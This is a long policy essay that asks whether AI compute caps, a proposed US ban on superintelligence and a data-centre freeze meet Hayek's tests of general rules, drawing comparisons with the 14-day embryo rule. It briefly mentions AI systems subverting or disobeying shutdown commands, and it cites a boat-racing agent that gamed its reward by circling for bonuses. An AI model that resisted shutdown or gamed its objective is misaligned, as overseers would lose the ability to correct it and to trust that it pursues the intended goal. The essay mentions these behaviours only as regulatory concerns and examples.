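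Thierer's *On Pausing AI* (2023) recommends a discussion between Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers who opposed a proposed six-month pause. They expected governments to deal with particular risks from particular applications, but thought that stopping development of the underlying technology, especially by government ban, would be a serious mistake. Someone who worried only about the knowledge problem might prefer the ban, because rules for each application require officials to learn about hospitals, banks and car factories, while a flat ban on large training runs does not. Ng and LeCun seem to worry mainly about how much a ban would stop.

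Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls for continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies to head off dangers as they develop. Governments would take part, but the approach relies on persuasion rather than force, which a cap would use.

The same concern with lost progress appears in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson's review in Reason of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want to make AI research a crime, forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres by cyberattack or sabotage. Hayek would have treated these as three separate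 cases. Criminalising research is a prohibition, oversight of chip owners may involve something like a licence, and an attack on a particular building follows from a command. In its subtitle to the review, Reason condemned all three together as "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress".

Some supporters of prohibition want something narrower. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* opposes both a unilateral American ban on new data centres and deregulation, and calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence with checks on compliance. A critic worried about AI progress in general would have less to object to, but Thierer's doubts about surveillance and China would apply at least as strongly.

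Dean Ball is harder to classify, because his argument is about when to make rules and leaves open which kind to make. He prefers to wait until a problem takes shape, since early rules are hard to undo and may bring about the outcomes they were meant to prevent. Ball was the main staff author of the White House's AI Action Plan and has since talked to Persuasion about regulating transformative technology under radical uncertainty. He opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but supported its successor, SB 53.

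### Postrel's criteria

In *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998), the journalist Virginia Postrel gives a fuller account of which rules a supporter of experimentation can accept. She contrasts "stasis", a society that changes only with a central authority's permission, with "dynamism", an open-ended society in which people create and trade under predictable rules. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2021) reproduces, she divides dynamism's opponents into reactionaries, who want rules that ban change, and technocrats, who want rules that control outcomes.

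The knowledge problem works well against technocrats, who have to know which outcomes to aim for and how to reach them. A reactionary who wants things to stay as they are needs to know much less, so Postrel needs a different argument against him. She argues that a dynamic society makes use of the human urge to create and discover, which makes the world richer.

She sets out five criteria for good rules in an article adapted from the book, Reason's *The Bonds of Life*. In brief, such rules:

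1. let people act on their own knowledge;
2. apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways;
3. allow commitments that people can understand, rely on and enforce;
4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
5. provide a framework within which people can set up more specific rules that compete with one another.

Postrel bases the first criterion on the knowledge problem. In 1966 New York would not let the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon work until he passed a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, techniques he had spent his career replacing. A board that approved AI projects could make the same mistake. A compute cap involves no such board, and a laboratory may use any technique within the limit. But the cap forbids any larger run, even if the laboratory has excellent grounds for thinking it harmless.

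A compute cap does fairly well on the criterion of generic units. Postrel's example is the shipping container, which fits on a ship, train or truck whether it holds chainsaws or Barbie dolls. A FLOP is similarly generic, since it counts the same whether a run trains a chemistry model or a chatbot. But containers are useful because people can combine as many as they want, and a cap limits how much compute anyone may combine. A ban on models "more capable than the best existing one" has the further disadvantage that somebody must define capability, and Postrel distrusts laws that fix categories in a changing field. A numerical cap is also easy to understand and plan around, as the third criterion requires, as long as lawmakers don't change it.

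The fourth criterion is the hardest for a cap to meet. Under Postrel's rules, people can criticise an idea by example as well as in words. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a 1,000-ton press in two hours, half the time Toyota took. Toyota set out to beat that and eventually cut the time to three minutes. A laboratory that thinks a cap is too low cannot make its case this way, because it would have to train the larger model. But a supporter of caps could use Postrel's statement, under the same criterion, that nobody should have the privilege of running experiments "insulated from the effects of failure". A laboratory whose model could do far more damage than the laboratory could pay for has something close to that privilege.

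Whether a cap meets the fifth criterion depends on how much of the world it covers. Postrel does not mind rigid rules if people can leave or compete with them. She admires the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who spent more than a decade working out a system that assigns each boat its fishing spots through the year. Although the system resembles a route order, she approves of it because the fishers wrote it themselves from their own knowledge of the sites, they can still change it, and other fisheries do things differently. A cap in one country likewise leaves other countries free to try something else, but a worldwide prohibition of the kind ControlAI wants is designed to prevent that.

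So Postrel could accept much of the form of a national cap, but probably not the cap itself. She would object mainly because it stops experiments, and only slightly because of what lawmakers have to know to adopt it.

### Supporters of rules who start from the same ideas

People who accept these ideas do not all oppose rules for AI. Acemoglu accepts Hayek's point about the creation of information but still wants governments to regulate AI. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, applies Postrel's criteria and agrees with the critics that parts of the AI safety movement lean towards stasis. Her examples include the 2023 push to license the training of the most advanced models, efforts to keep dangerous technology in few hands, and the common assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. In August 2023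 she helped organise two workshops on how licensing might work, and came away thinking it was not feasible, at least at that time.

Toner finds other rules acceptable. Transparency requirements give people information they can act on, make criticism easier and help companies make credible promises. Whistleblower protections do much the same, and independent auditors can check whether companies keep their word. A disclosure rule that binds every large developer spreads knowledge, so the government does not have to gather it all itself. But disclosure rules do not stop anyone from training a model, and Toner's support for them does not imply support for a cap, which she does not discuss.

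Toner comes closer to the question of a cap when she considers how AI might affect dynamism. If AI systems kill people or take control from them, or if a small group uses AI to seize and keep power, decentralised experiment ends. People who value experiment therefore have their own reason to accept a limit that prevents this. Toner adds that preventing it by concentrating power on a massive scale would also be a failure. A flat prohibition has an advantage here over a licensing office, which decides who may build what, though enforcing a prohibition worldwide could also require a great deal of power.

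### How strong is the presumption for experiment?

A critic who rejects even a simple cap uses part of the knowledge problem, the claim that nobody can foresee what people would have discovered without the cap. To conclude that there should be no cap, the critic must also say what lawmakers should do when the dangers are unknown too.

Suppose a planned training run has a one in ten chance of leading to a discovery worth $5 billion and a one in 100 chance of causing an accident that costs $100 billion. On average, a cap that stops the run sacrifices $500 million and saves $1 billion. If the chance of an accident is one in 400, the average saving is only $250 million, and the cap does more harm than good. Hayek's argument doesn't help lawmakers choose between one in 100 and one in 400. Lawmakers who follow the presumption for experiment in effect act on the lower figure until an accident shows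 that it was too low.

This view has some merit. Dickinson recounts how people expected disaster from printing, novels, radio, comic books and television, and how society adapted to all of them. He also notes that the risks of a new technology are often visible at once and exaggerated, while its benefits are spread out and slow to appear. Lawmakers who start with a bias towards fear may need a rule of thumb to counter it.

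But experts have also been too complacent. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recall that in early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. For more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. Such errors are a reason to distrust officials who claim to know where a technology is heading, and also to doubt that anyone will notice a danger in time if the law waits for it to appear.

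Society could also survive being wrong about Dickinson's examples. If a comic book did some harm, people could sue the publisher or pass a law the following year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation and so leaves nobody able to learn from the mistake. Toner dislikes the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy, and she suspects that many dangerous technologies are grey, with risks that depend on how society handles them. If AI is pale grey, the presumption is a good reason to reject a cap. That reason weakens the closer AI is to black, however little officials know about its uses.

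## Are compute caps and training bans general rules?

Whether a limit on AI is a general rule depends on how lawmakers word it. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which contains both a compute limit and a training ban. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

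Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the main provisions:

- a pause on work on advanced AI systems, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations;
- a permanent ban on building or deploying artificial superintelligence;
- a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose rules would end the pause, and from which any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter.

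The pause depends on a number, but the ban depends on a description that somebody has to interpret, and the department would have a good deal of discretion. The wording matters because the penalties are severe. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

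### The pause at 10²⁵ operations

The pause easily meets most of Hayek's tests. It applies to a kind of action that may recur, and it names no company or purpose.

A laboratory can also work out beforehand whether a planned run would break the rule. If it has 20,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it will reach 10²⁵ operations on the twelfth day, so it has to stop before then. A judge needs only the laboratory's records to decide a case. Legislators still have to define what belongs to a single run, for instance whether failed attempts count, and inspectors will have to enforce that definition. But legislators can write it in general terms before anyone starts training.

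The pause is purely prohibitive, so a developer may still use its chips to train ten smaller models or look for methods that need less compute. The pause has a lasting purpose, to protect the public from systems that nobody can control, and it does not favour one use of AI over another.

It is less certain that the pause meets the test of equality. The sponsors say the penalties apply to "any person or entity", and their summaries mention no exception for the armed forces or the national laboratories. But if courts decided that "entity" does not include the government, officials could do what they forbid everyone else to do, and the pause would fail the test.

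The pause may also favour companies that have already trained large models. A ban on phosphorus matches soon treats old and new makers alike because people use up last year's matches, but a trained model does not wear out. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. A company that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations last year might therefore keep selling its model throughout the pause, while a newcomer would have to wait to train a similar one. Lawmakers could not fix this by punishing the earlier training without breaking Hayek's rule against punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time. They could also ban sales of the older models, which would treat companies more equally but take away products that many people already use.

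### Better than people at most things

Like the pause, the ban on superintelligence is general, because it describes a kind of system and names nobody. But it is much less certain than the pause. The sponsors' press release defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one that is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity.

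"Human" could mean an average adult or the best specialist in each field. "Most domains" requires a list of domains, and the result depends on how finely someone divides it. Skill at chess, Go and poker counts as three domains if the list separates the games, but as one if it groups them together. Suppose a model outperforms the average adult in 90 of 100 fields and the best specialist in 40. It is a superintelligence if "human" means an average adult, but not if it means the best specialist.

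Nobody can directly test whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. A court would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how the system performed in simulated attacks, and on experts who may disagree about what that evidence means.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their wording within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance in most domains.

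The difference could matter for models that already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. If he was right, the wording of 3 September might have made it a crime to develop or deploy Astra, while the later wording would allow a system that only equals people.

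Other statements by the sponsors widen the ban further. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also dated 3 September, included systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". A system could have that ability and still be far worse than people at most things. In the 23 September release, removing such abilities had become one of the tasks the department would supervise.

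A court could not rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", either. Common Dreams reports in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would from now on say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under that usage, the term would cover all AI, including spam filters.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer can count operations before a training run begins but cannot measure what a model can do until after developing it. Before then, the developer can at best predict the model's abilities from those of its last one. The canner, by contrast, can find out whether his solder is lawful before he seals any cans.

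The bill may soften this a little. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who recklessly violate the law. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason. A developer whose model turned out unexpectedly capable might then avoid prison, but a jury would have to decide what counts as a good reason, and Hayek distrusted laws that left such questions open.

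Every statute has some unclear cases. A ban on vehicles in a park is clear about lorries and unclear about skateboards, and most people can live with that. A ban on building a superintelligence is unclear in the important cases, because the developers of the most capable models, whom it is meant to stop, cannot be certain that they are not building one. If certainty depends on how many disputes never reach court, as Hayek suggested, the ban is certain mainly for those who would never have broken it, such as companies that make spam filters.

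The department could make the ban more certain by publishing a list of tests and a pass mark before developers start their training runs, and keeping to both. Hayek allowed agencies to draft rules on those terms. Developers would still have to predict how a new model would score, but they and the judge would at least know which tests it had to pass.

### The department's discretion

It is too early to say whether the department would work by rules, because nobody has written them. The sponsors want it to establish "clear rules and model review processes". According to the Los Angeles Times, developers would need federal approval after the pause before they deployed an advanced system. The pause would therefore give way to licensing, since each deployment would be unlawful until an authority approved it.

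The department could write its rules like those Hayek accepted for selling poisons, under which anyone who meets the published conditions can claim a permit in court. For example, it might promise a charter to every developer that guards its models against theft, reports accidents within three days and passes a published set of tests. If the department refused a developer that had met these conditions, the developer could sue, and a judge could decide the case from the facts.

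The department could also grant charters to developers whose work is "in the public interest". A judge would then have nothing definite to check, as with a permit that depends on "local need". The department would have to compare the likely uses of different models, and Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge would apply fully. The sponsors' description fits either version, so a member of Congress who votes for the bill can know what the pause forbids, but not what the department will allow afterwards.

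Orders about individual systems raise similar doubts. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order the owners of potentially dangerous systems to disconnect them from the internet, modify them or disable them. Each order would be a command because it would concern a particular system. Hayek accepted commands such as the destruction of diseased cattle if a judge could check them against a rule, for instance by asking whether the cattle were infected. A judge could also check the department's orders if it shut down every model that had disobeyed a shutdown instruction in a published test. But if it shut down any model its staff considered potentially dangerous, the judge could do little more than ask whether they were sincere.

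The sponsors' examples could lead to either general rules or discretionary commands. Casar says the bill would immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, such as the capacity to develop biochemical weapons or to build new AI without people. That halt could become a general rule. Stan reports that the official summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, which means somebody has to judge how to respond when it appears.

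Sanders and Casar also want a board of AI experts to give the department independent scientific advice. The board could help the department choose sensible tests, but its advice would not make a vague decision easier for a court to review.

### The data centre bill and its 20 megawatts

Six months earlier, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, in the U.S. Senate. The bill would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Its main threshold is 20 megawatts of electric power, and it does not mention training compute.

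A site counts as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and is equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or to cool individual components with liquid. An engineer can check this from the plans without asking what the owner wants the chips for. Because the definition ignores purpose, it would also include a 25-megawatt supercomputer used only to forecast the weather, if its processors were liquid-cooled. A definition that includes some harmless cases can still be a general rule, though including them is a good argument against it.

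The bill also has an alternative definition with no numerical threshold, under which a site of any size counts if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale". This removes much of the certainty the 20-megawatt line would have given. A company planning a 12-megawatt site to run chatbots knows it is below the line but has to guess whether a court would say it operates models at scale.

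A site can also stay within the power limit and still exceed the limit of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A site with 10,000 chips would then draw only 14 megawatts. If each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site would pass 10²⁵ operations in a little over 23 days. A power limit restricts how fast one site can train a model, but the owner can compensate by training for longer.

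Like the pause, the freeze helps companies that have already built. Work on new sites may not "commence or proceed", so a company with a half-finished data hall could not complete it. A company whose hall opened in February could keep renting out its chips, probably at a higher price. The bill would therefore hurt slower builders more, even though it treats all future construction alike.

S. 4214 is unusual in how it would end. The freeze lasts until Congress has passed one or more laws that meet a list of conditions, and one of those laws expressly ends it. The laws must ensure, among other things, that:

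- the government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI;
- new data centres do not raise anyone's electricity bill;
- affected communities can reject a new data centre;
- new data centres create union jobs.

These conditions have less legal force than they seem to. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could end the freeze even if none of them had been met. S. 4214 is therefore an ordinary prohibition with a statement of what its sponsor would like in return for repealing it. This makes the rule more certain, because the freeze remains in force until a new statute ends it, and a builder need not guess whether workers have received a fair share of the gains.

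It works less well on the test of particular ends. During the freeze, the bill does not direct builders towards any particular result. But the conditions for ending the freeze go well beyond the dangers of large data centres, which suggests that it is partly a means of bargaining over wages, wealth and electricity prices. Hayek accepted rules that serve a lasting purpose such as health, but a health rule such as a ban on phosphorus matches would look odd if it lasted only until Congress passed a law on match workers' pensions.

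Some of the remaining provisions require an official's judgement. The Secretary of Commerce would have to stop exports of computer hardware for large-scale AI to any country without "comparable" laws, and someone has to decide which foreign laws are comparable. To enforce the freeze, the bill allows the Secretary of Energy to inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. It sets no fine or prison term for breaking the freeze.

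### A rule for a few known firms

A developer might object that the pause at 10²⁵ operations is general only in form, because anyone in Congress could name the main companies it would stop. The pause might then be no better than Germany's customs rate for brown or dappled cows, which singled out one country without naming it.

The group above the line has grown quickly, however. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates developers' compute use, dates the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above the line. Some came from the same developers, so there are fewer firms than models, but a description that fitted one company in early 2023 fitted several two years later. The cows' summer pasture, by contrast, would stay in the same mountains for as long as the tariff lasted.

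A rule's description may also fit few people, or nobody yet, without being aimed at anyone in particular. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration forbade civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over land. For decades, Concorde was almost the only airliner the rule could have affected. But the rule had an obvious reason, the sonic boom, and would have applied equally to an American competitor. Hayek's definition requires that a rule cover an unknown number of future cases, so a rule can be general even if few people already do what it forbids.

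This does not answer the objection completely, because lawmakers can choose a number that catches a particular firm. Suppose that five developers have announced runs of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 × 10²⁶ operations. A cap at 7 × 10²⁶ would stop only the largest, which would benefit its rivals. A cap at 10²⁵ would stop all five. The lower cap would slow progress more, but it is harder to explain as an attack on one company. The European Union's AI Act had also already adopted that number for other reasons, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, another US bill, uses 10²⁶ and lets the Secretary propose a new definition by rule. Such a power would make it easier to move the line to help or hurt a known firm, unless the Secretary had to give reasons that a court could review.

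Hayek's own check was whether majorities both inside and outside the class favour the distinction. Opinion inside the class is mixed on the Ban Act. The Los Angeles Times quotes two supporters who work at leading developers, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer. Employees may share the public's fears, but the companies' owners would bear most of the loss. S. 4214 quotes some of the companies' executives in its findings. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. Neither statement amounts to support for this bill, because an American statute can stop a company's domestic competitors but not its Chinese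 ones. The sponsors do want the United States to seek international agreements, and opinion inside the class might change if it obtained them.

A judge who asked why the lawmakers chose this description would find some hostility to particular people in their language. Sanders wants to stop "AI oligarchs" and objects to leaving the future to a handful of them. The findings of S. 4214 name fourteen people, and for five of them they give a fortune in dollars or a place among the richest people in the world. They also mention Mark Zuckerberg's data centre in Louisiana.

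The prohibitions are harder to explain that way. The limits of 10²⁵ operations and 20 megawatts don't depend on how rich the owner is, and they would also apply to a university or a charity. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so compute has some relation to the danger that the sponsors describe, though whoever chooses the number has to judge how closely it tracks that danger. On this evidence, and despite the speeches, the pause looks more like the match ban than the tariff, which relied on the colour of a cow, a trait unrelated to any harm. The case for S. 4214 as a general rule is weaker, because sharing the wealth of the large technology companies is one of its stated conditions for ending the freeze.

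### Does a pause lose the predictability of a rule?

People can plan around a temporary rule if they know when it will end. The March 2023 open letter, which S. 4214 quotes, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A laboratory that had to stop for exactly six months could keep its staff, rent out its chips and choose a date to start again.

The pause in the Ban Act has no fixed end date. According to Stan, it ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A large department nearly always has some vacancies, and people can argue about how clear a rule is. A government that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving ten posts empty, while one that liked AI could end it early by hiring quickly and publishing two pages of rules. During the pause, a laboratory would know exactly what it may not do, but it would not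 know the terms of its future charter or whether to renew the lease on its chips for three months or three years.

So the uncertainty comes more from the pause's open end and the discretion that follows it than from the pause being temporary. Lawmakers could remove much of it by setting an end date or by tying the end to a publicly observable event, such as the publication of a final rule. Some other proposals would create even more uncertainty than the Ban Act. S. 4214 quotes a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely. Unless a law specified who decides when scientists agree, no developer could know when that ban had ended.

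A fixed end date raises a different problem, because Hayek accepted factory laws only if the government meant them to be permanent. Most of such a law's immediate effects fall on known firms, but over decades it affects many people whom nobody could have identified at the start. A six-month pause has few effects beyond the immediate ones. It stops companies that had planned large training runs for those months, and a legislator could probably list them from news reports. A shorter pause is easier to plan around, and it more closely resembles an order to those companies.

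Supporters might reply that the danger is an emergency, for which Hayek allowed temporary measures that would otherwise break his rules. Sanders calls AI an existential threat. Hayek had in mind threats that people can usually see, such as invasion or rebellion, and many members of Congress do not agree that there is an emergency. His main precaution, which would still apply if there is one, was to separate the body that declares an emergency from the body that acts on it. Under the Ban Act, Congress would start the pause but the department would largely control when it ended. S. 4214 follows Hayek's advice more closely, because only an act of Congress can end the freeze. But it does not follow his advice on compensation, because it offers nothing to the owner of a half-built data centre.

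### The tests side by side

| Test | Pause at 10²⁵ operations | Ban on superintelligence | Charters and shutdown orders | Data centre freeze (S. 4214) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Yes | Charters could be; each order concerns one system | Yes |
| Equal | Yes, if it binds the government; helps owners of existing models | Yes, if it binds the government | Depends on rules not yet written | Yes for new work; helps owners of finished sites |
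| Known in advance | The limit is, the end is not | No, unless officials publish tests first | Not yet | 20 megawatts is; "at scale" is not |
| Mostly prohibitive | Yes | Yes | No, developers need approval | Yes |
| Independent of particular ends | Yes | Yes | Depends on the grounds for refusal | The freeze is; the conditions for ending it are not |
| Reviewable by courts | Yes, except for when it ends | Only in clear cases | Only if the criteria are definite | Mostly |

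## What must a lawmaker know to choose the limit?

The pause at 10²⁵ operations passes most of Hayek's tests, but so would a pause at 10²² or 10²⁸. The tests settle whether lawmakers may adopt a limit of this form, and leave open which number, if any, would be wise. A legislator who votes for a particular compute cap has to make assumptions about three things:

- whether compute tracks danger, so that larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models;
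- where danger begins, so that the number falls somewhere near the right place;
- what the forbidden runs would have yielded, so that the cap does not cost more than it saves.

Hayek's argument does not apply equally to all of these. How danger grows with compute is a scientific question, the kind he conceded to experts. Experts can also study where danger begins, though they may have to build larger models to do so. But they cannot report the full value of the forbidden runs, because it includes discoveries that nobody has made.

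### Compute as a proxy for danger

Computation is not harmful in itself, so a compute cap relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that lawmakers limit in place of the harm they want to prevent.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, uses two of the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's terms for the ways a proxy can fail to match its purpose. A rule is over-inclusive if it forbids things that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and under-inclusive if it permits things that its purpose gives good reason to forbid. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is both, because some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Lawmakers accept these errors because drivers and police can apply "55" much more easily than "drive safely".

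Governance misspecification is the paper's name for a worse case, in which the proxy works so badly that the rule fails to achieve its purpose. The name comes from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by finishing the course. The system scored more by driving in tight circles and repeatedly picking up the same bonuses, while crashing into other boats.

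The US Congress made a similar mistake in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. To settle a dispute about copying music at home, it allowed the copying but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital audio tape to become the usual home format, so it wrote a detailed definition of the recordings covered with tape in mind, and left out recordings on computer hard drives. Digital tape never became popular with consumers. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a court held that the Act did not cover the player. The court acknowledged that any manufacturer could now escape the Act by passing the music through a computer.

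This was a failure of knowledge in Hayek's sense. Nobody could know which recorder people would want until manufacturers had offered them several, but the law Congress wrote worked only if Congress guessed right. A compute cap also depends on a guess that developers will keep producing dangerous abilities mainly by using more compute.

Lawmakers can just as easily define a technology too broadly. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal it and start again.

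*The Governance Misspecification Problem* expects AI to be especially prone to such errors, because even the people who build the most advanced systems understand them poorly. It discusses a 2023 order by President Biden, since revoked, that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as viral genomes. The drafters evidently thought that biological data could make a model worrying at a thousandth of the compute, so they did not treat compute as a complete guide to danger. The paper still considers some compute threshold almost certainly necessary to make the order work, but expects any such number to become a worse proxy as computing gets cheaper and methods improve.

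Lawmakers could avoid a proxy by forbidding dangerous AI as such. The Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, does something similar by declaring combinations in restraint of trade illegal. But developers would then face the same uncertainty as under the ban on superintelligence. As a compromise, the paper suggests keeping the numerical cap and stating its purpose in the law so that courts can interpret the rule accordingly. The stated purpose would help a judge decide whether two closely linked runs count as one. But if the judge also used it to apply the cap to an alarming run that fell below it, developers would lose the certainty that made a number attractive.

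A legislator can choose a sensible cap without knowing which runs are dangerous, but it helps to know roughly how many are. Suppose developers plan 20 runs above 10²⁶ operations next year, of which two would lead to a disaster, and 200 runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, of which one would. A cap at 10²⁶ stops 18 harmless runs and prevents two disasters, so it is worth having if the harm from a disaster is more than nine times the value of a harmless run. Lowering the cap to 10²⁵ stops another 199 harmless runs and prevents one more disaster, so it is worth doing only if the harm is more than 199 times that value.

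A lawmaker setting a speed limit can estimate such proportions from accident records. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so a lawmaker setting a limit on AI has to rely on tests of existing models and on theory.

### A line that everyone can count to

Even if compute tracks danger well, somebody must still pick a number. The European Union chose 10²⁵ operations for its AI Act, and Biden chose 10²⁶ for his executive order. No experiment has shown that danger begins at either number, but lawmakers have managed with partly arbitrary limits before.

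In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists stop research on a human embryo by its fourteenth day, and Parliament wrote this limit into law in 1990. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), Warnock freely admitted that the number was arbitrary, though she denied that the committee had picked it at random. She said she wanted a clear limit and that "everyone can count up to 14".

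Biology narrowed the choice to around 14 days, when the primitive streak appears and the embryo begins to form the layers of cells from which its organs will develop. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that this is also about when an embryo can no longer split into twins. Thirteen or fifteen days would have fitted these facts nearly as well. The law also allows for embryos that develop quickly, since research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates the field in Britain.

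To choose this limit, Parliament needed some embryology and a moral view about when an embryo deserves protection, but it did not need to know what each laboratory hoped to learn. Many other countries adopted a version of the rule. The rule hardly restricted research at first, because laboratories could not yet keep embryos alive for two weeks.

Now they increasingly can, and the HFEA has recommended a longer limit. Under its proposal, researchers could apply case by case to continue past day 14, up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. An opinion piece in BioNews reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research has already relaxed its recommendation that scientists follow the 14-day rule.

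Parliament has so far kept the 14-day limit on embryo research. Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025) records a health minister's statement in July 2025 that her department had no current plans to extend it. In *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics promised a final report on the rule by mid-2026, but its *Public dialogue* page, updated in December 2025, still presents the rule's future as an open question.

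The Netherlands recently loosened a different restriction. Dutch scientists could previously study only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were already too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let them create embryos for research, one of the most divisive questions in the field. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the 14-day limit still applies.

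The change the HFEA wants would extend the limit and also make it a different kind of rule. British embryo research already requires a licence, so the 14-day limit now binds the officials who grant licences as well as the scientists. Under the change, officials would have to judge whether each project deserved the extra time between day 14 and day 28, which a flat 28-day limit would not require.

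A compute cap would be about as easy to apply as the 14-day rule for embryo research, but lawmakers would have less to guide them in choosing where to set it. Embryologists can see a primitive streak and know roughly when to expect one. Nobody has found an amount of training compute at which AI models reliably acquire some dangerous ability.

The 14-day rule also held back little research in its early years, but a compute cap may restrict AI development immediately, depending on where it is set. A cap well above the largest training run so far would stop nothing for a while, and lawmakers could use that time to study the question. The pause in the Ban Act would restrict developers from the first day, because they already train models above its limit.

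### What the forbidden runs would have yielded

A clear line does not answer the critics' main objection, that nobody knows what benefits the forbidden work would bring. Many scientists think that studying embryos beyond day 14 could explain some miscarriages and congenital disorders. But the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that people know relatively little about that stage of development. This is presumably in part because the law forbids them to study it. Chemists can go on testing lead solder after a government bans it in food cans, but a limit on research forbids the experiment itself, so the benefits lost to the limit stay hard to measure for as long as it lasts.

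A compute cap has the same drawback. Lawmakers can extrapolate from smaller models, but the most valuable results may be those that smaller models gave no reason to expect.

Supporters of a cap can reply that lawmakers need only an average value for the runs it forbids and do not have to rank projects. The legislator in the example above compared a disaster with a typical harmless run, without asking whether a chemistry model was worth more than a chatbot. This makes the problem easier but does not remove it. An insurer can set a premium without knowing whose house will burn down because it has records of past fires. Lawmakers have no comparable records, since the average value of a forbidden run includes discoveries of a kind nobody has made before.

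Supporters can also reply that developers are just as ignorant of catastrophic risk. Hayek wanted the person on the spot to decide because that person knows his own circumstances and learns the rest from prices. A developer knows its chips and its customers, but it does not know whether its next model will help somebody make a biological weapon. Prices convey little about this risk because most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. This shared ignorance removes the usual reason for deferring to the developer on this question, though it does not show that officials would judge better.

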